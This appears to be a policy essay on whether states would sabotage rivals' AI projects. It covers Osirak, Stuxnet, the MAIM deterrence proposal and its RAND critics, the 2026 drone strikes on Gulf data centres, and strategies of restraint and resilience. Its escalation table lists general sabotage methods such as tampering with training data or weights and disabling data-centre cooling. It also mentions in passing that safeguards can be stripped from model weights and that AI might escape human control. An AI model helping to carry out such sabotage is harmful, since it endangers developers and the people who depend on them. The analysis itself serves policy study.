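An American attack on the Soviet Union would probably not have worked. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but did not expect it to force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. NSC 68, the 1950 report that called for more military spending, rejected preventive war partly for the same reason and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

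The United States did not delay its rival by holding back, but it avoided a third world war. An attack looked unlikely to work, so the case is weak evidence of what a state leading in AI would do if it expected an attack to succeed with few losses.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Israel attacked before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A strike on an AI project has a similar deadline, because once training ends the owner can copy the weights to other sites, and destroying the data centre would no longer destroy the model.

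The raid had only minor immediate consequences for Israel. The UN Security Council condemned it unanimously, and the United States held back deliveries of fighter aircraft for a few months. Iraq was at war with Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so it could do little to retaliate.

Scholars disagree about how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. But the reactor was under international inspection and was not well suited to making plutonium, so Iraq might not have built a bomb in that time even without the raid. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the raid made matters worse. Iraq's nuclear work had lacked direction, and after the raid Saddam Hussein began a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. By one Iraqi scientist's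 account, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Foreign intelligence agencies missed much of this, and the programme ended only after the Gulf War and years of inspections.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The operation killed nobody and did not start a war, and its deniability may have helped prevent one.

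American officials told the New York Times that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the effect was much smaller, since Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during that period. The worm also escaped and infected tens of thousands of other computers, so anyone could study how it worked. Iran expanded its own cyber forces, and the United States later charged Iranians with attacks on American banks that began in 2011.

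### What a delay is worth

A delay is worth much less than permanent prevention if the rival ends up in the same position afterwards. With δ at 0.9, a two-year delay is worth 19% as much as stopping the shift forever, and a ten-year delay is worth 65%. By the best estimate of the delay it caused, Stuxnet therefore achieved a modest gain, and it did so against a country without nuclear weapons.

A delay could matter more in a race for AGI, because it also changes who is ahead. A setback of seven months would erase the average American lead over China, and a follower that kept working could take the lead. But Iraq still had its scientists after Osirak was destroyed. A leading AI company would likewise keep its engineers, its methods and perhaps copies of its latest weights after an attack on its data centre, and its government would have good reason to hide the next data centre.

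## Threats of sabotage as a deterrent, and the alternatives

A government that could delay a rival's AI project but not end it may gain more by threatening an attack than by making one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a deterrent based on such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state seeking dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. A state that understands this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent needs no treaty as long as governments recognise their situation.

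### From spying to air strikes

The attacker would begin with mild measures and turn to harsher ones if those failed. The steps and examples below come from Hendrycks and colleagues. The last column lists what a victim would probably notice.

| Step | Examples | What the victim would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, spying on phones and buildings | Probably nothing |
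| Covert sabotage | Tampering with training data or weights, making chips fail more often, stealing weights | A disappointing model with no obvious cause |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, deleting code | An attack, but perhaps not who was behind it |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | An attack, and usually who was behind it |
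| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | An open conflict |

Sabotage may be easier to hide in AI than in most industries, because training a large model is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong. Engineers might blame a poor result on bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so they can avoid using missiles, and think strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary.

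They also think attacking a data centre is easier than defending one. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be harder to cool, and expanding it to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and building underground does not stop hackers or bribed employees. Hendrycks and Khoja, answering critics in September 2025, added that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

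### Keeping the threat stable

Hendrycks and colleagues ask governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They want large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want rivals to allow inspections, so that nobody sabotages a site that only runs chatbots. Human inspectors would learn secrets by checking a site's code, but AI inspectors might eventually be able to check it and report only whether the site was following the rules.

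Hendrycks and colleagues' least intuitive request is that states leave their data centres exposed, through understandings not to fortify them. These would resemble the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

Deterrence by sabotage is difficult to combine with protecting AI models from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists, but MAIM depends on rival states being able to penetrate the same laboratories. Oscar Delaney suggests in his IAPS analysis that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of security, because it would hide projects from rivals and make cyberattacks less effective. A laboratory would then have to keep out criminals while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, which could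 steal the weights as well as sabotage the training.

### Prevention instead of punishment

MAIM is a form of deterrence by denial, because it threatens to make a bid for dominance fail before it can do harm, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They therefore reject the objection that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to punish, since a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it can't identify the saboteur.

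But denial has to work very reliably when the prize is large. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and a bid for it costs 10. If sabotage makes the bid fail and does no other harm, the state risks only the 10, so it should go ahead unless its rivals have at least a 90% chance of stopping it.

| Value of dominance | Cost of the bid | Extra punishment if it fails | Chance of being stopped that deters the bid |
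|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

The governments that value dominance most are therefore the hardest to deter. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique of MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a version of this problem, arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having rivals destroy the project, so it might as well try. Abecassis, another critic, argued that an attack would not hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

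Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even if the rival continues. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which has the same effect as raising the cost of the bid from 10 to 30 in the table. It might also choose less dangerous methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it continued anyway, other states would have better evidence of its intentions.

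They add that MAIM only has to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can set up a verification system. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that sabotage merely delays a project, but only if governments use the delay to reach an agreement.

### Where is the line?

A threat of sabotage must be tied to an act that the rival can avoid. But AI research is being automated gradually, and Delaney points out that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that China never has an obvious moment to act. Abecassis fears that once AI fully takes over its own development, it could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond.

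Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line where a huge fleet of AI systems takes over designing the next generation without human help, because they expect superintelligence to take months or years more. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague a line, but deny that deterrence needs a precise one. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold. If all other communication failed, a rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

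The cyberattack example is easier than the AI case because everyone can see when a power grid has failed. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 but did none of it fully autonomously, so Anthropic had not crossed the proposed line. A rival that waited for full autonomy might act too late, but one that acted when Claude led half of the research would be attacking a company that had not yet crossed the line.

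Sabotage also cannot serve as a warning if it stays secret. If engineers blame bad luck for a failed training run, they don't learn which actions a rival won't tolerate. To warn the victim, the attacker has to reveal the attack and what provoked it, which makes retaliation more likely.

### Could the threats cause a war or speed up the race?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that its rivals are defending themselves. But a government that saw its AI project as defensive would treat an attack on it as aggression.

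The RAND critics also worried that states would attack on the basis of poor intelligence. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame that danger on the race itself. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Agreed steps of escalation would give it less drastic options to try first.

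Abandoning MAIM would not remove the fear behind it. But MAIM encourages armed forces to prepare attacks in peacetime, and some of those preparations look alarming. An engineer who finds foreign malware in a data centre's cooling system cannot tell whether it is there as a deterrent or for an imminent attack.

Mazarr doubts that the harsher threats are believable. He says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. His objection matters less if cyberattacks would be enough, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

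Threats could also speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could use it to prevent the attack, so the threat gives states a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project from sabotage takes time and money away from research, and that an opaque, heavily protected race without MAIM would be more dangerous. Their reply is more convincing if superintelligence is years away, because a developer that expected to finish within a few months could skip the protection and rush to finish first.

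### The data centres that Iran hit

The 2026 war with Iran provides some evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed this the next day (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. The Uptime Institute considers it the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

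Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that this did not work because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Six months later, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still offline.

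By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, including one in Iran, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The article dates the first attack to 30 April, which cannot be right given Amazon's statements in March. Iran hit the Bahrain site again on 21 July, saying it did so because Amazon provides cloud computing for American military intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the US military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence work. It is not publicly known whether the attacks affected that work.

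The attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. Drones are cheap, and an attacker doesn't have to hit the chips. Winter-Levy pointed out that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a site fully offline. But most of Amazon's affected customers resumed work in other regions, so destroying a data centre does not necessarily stop the work done there. A developer that trained its best model at a single site would lose more than Amazon's customers did, unless it had spare chips elsewhere.

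The attacks are much weaker evidence about whether China would dare to strike the United States. Iran was already at war, the targets were close by, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

The UAE's response is a problem for MAIM. The government had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi but is now revising the project because of the war, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) says a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus. The UAE is also considering underground sites, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

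Hendrycks and Khoja would see it as a sign of belligerence if a rival hardened its AI development while refusing to negotiate or open up. But a state can have an innocent reason for hardening, as the UAE does, so a rival could easily misread it. Splitting up the UAE's campus would also give an attacker more targets to hit without hiding them. Satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts, and the UAE would need 500 of them to provide 5 gigawatts.

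### How likely is MAIM to slow AI?

Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence: about 70%.
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: about 60%.
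- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten would give 39%.

The same figures imply a 42% chance that China attacks and causes a delay of at least six months, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States does not back down. The second outcome need not mean nuclear war, since the United States might continue in better-protected sites. But a 17% chance is too high for anyone who accepts the estimates to treat MAIM as a safe way to slow AI. Delaney also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, so multiplying the estimates may not give accurate probabilities.

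Whether MAIM would be desirable is a separate question. Someone who thinks developers will lose control of superintelligence without a long pause might accept a risk of war to get one, but anyone who thinks control is achievable, or that nuclear war would be worse than losing control, should be much less willing.

### Promising not to use the advantage

The leading state could also try to reassure its rivals about what it would do with superintelligence. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show restraint, by which they mean deciding not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this possibility, arguing that American assurances would not comfort Russia, for example. Patell and Guest think Hendrycks and Khoja overlook ways a state can build trust.

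Such a promise faces the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide into two parts. The power shift problem is that penalties that would restrain the United States today might do little to restrain it after AI had made it far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change, and even the president who made the promise may become more aggressive once dominance looks achievable.

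A government can try to make its promise more believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would hold it to | Voters may not mind, and other countries may no longer be able to punish it |
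| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to mobilise troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets placed in escrow | The deposit may be too small |

The examples of sunk and instalment costs come from studies of how states show that they are willing to fight. They work less well for showing restraint. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 100 from crushing its rivals. It would pay a sunk cost of 20 to avoid an attack before it was ready, so its rivals could learn nothing about its intentions from the payment. A deposit of 50 would not restrain it either, because it could give up the 50 and take the 100. A deposit of 120 would in principle, but its holder would have to keep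 it from a country that could get its way on everything, which seems impossible if the advantage is decisive.

The United States could instead make itself unable to crush its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily remove many of the safeguards. Rivals would need to check the known systems and be convinced that there were no secret ones. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. Passing the restriction from each system to the next would prevent unrestricted successors, but it could also make a mistake permanent.

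Patell and Guest suggest simpler measures for the near future, such as regular diplomacy and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. They doubt any one measure would be enough but think several together might be.

The case for an American promise of restraint is stronger when rivals are uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it in that case, and a 60% chance that it would then use it against China. The chance of all three is about 25%, above the 19% at which the declining state attacked in the earlier worked example. If American measures cut the chance of use against China from 60% to 40%, the combined chance falls to about 17% and China holds back. The promise would not have to last forever if China expected to catch up later.

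The American government has so far given its rivals little reassurance. An official plan describes AI as a race for global dominance, so rivals would have reason to doubt a pledge of restraint.

### Surviving the race

RAND researchers have proposed two strategies that rely mainly on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would have the United States protect its AI industry from attack and develop ways to counter the new weapons that rivals might build with AI. It aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible for a world with advanced AI, rather than to win the race or slow it.

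The strategy follows the Cold War practice of protecting one's own forces so that an enemy gains little by striking first. But unlike a missile in a hardened silo, which helps deter war without making its owner more dominant, a hardened data centre could also protect a bid for superintelligence. A rival might therefore become more anxious as it lost its best chance to stop the project.

Mazarr tries to reduce that anxiety with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the opposite of MAIM. Each would spy on the other to avoid surprises and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would disperse and defend its data centres, improve cybersecurity and prepare to operate through disruption, so that its society would be harder to damage. Mazarr admits that the two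 countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

The plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Mazarr expects new drugs and weapons to need years of testing and production, so no single moment would let one country dominate the other. Much of the evidence on laboratories and factories supports him. But gradual progress can still be fast. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This does not point to a sudden leap, but if the acceleration continued, a thousand small steps might take only a year or two. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a quick, decisive advantage might still try to sabotage each other.

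Britain is trying a more conventional diplomatic approach. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia. The proposal deals more directly with AI escaping human control, a danger that rivals share, than with one country using AI to dominate another. Independent checks could help with both. Without them, a government could pledge to keep humans in control while giving up almost nothing.

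### How large a prize does each strategy assume?

| Strategy | Assumed prize | Treatment of data centres | When it works worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Enough power to threaten rivals' survival | Leave them exposed and open to inspection | The prize is so valuable that a likely failure does not deter the leader |
| Credible restraint | Possibly decisive, but rivals are unsure | Allow checks on AI systems and computing power | Rivals are certain that the leader can and will crush them |
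| AGI Rideout | No particular size | Make them resilient | One state gains an advantage that resilience cannot counter |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Large but gradual and uneven | Disperse, defend and harden them | Progress is too fast for rivals to adapt |

MAIM depends on AGI giving an overwhelming advantage to the first state that builds it. If AGI brought only faster growth and better conventional weapons, China would have much less reason to risk war by attacking American data centres, and the United States would have less reason to expect such an attack. Patell and Guest start from the same feared outcome, but their argument does not require it to be likely, because a rival's mistaken fear can be just as dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller similarly treat the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a cause of the danger, whether or not the expectation is correct.

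A government that does not know the size of the prize might want to combine these strategies, but some parts conflict. It cannot both leave its data centres exposed for MAIM and harden them for AGI Rideout. It also cannot promise not to attack a rival's AI while threatening to do so, unless the promise covers only projects that stay below an agreed line. To enforce such a line without relying on spies, each side would need a way to verify what the other was building. Delaney recommends research on verification both to people who favour MAIM and to people who would rather see the United States race ahead.
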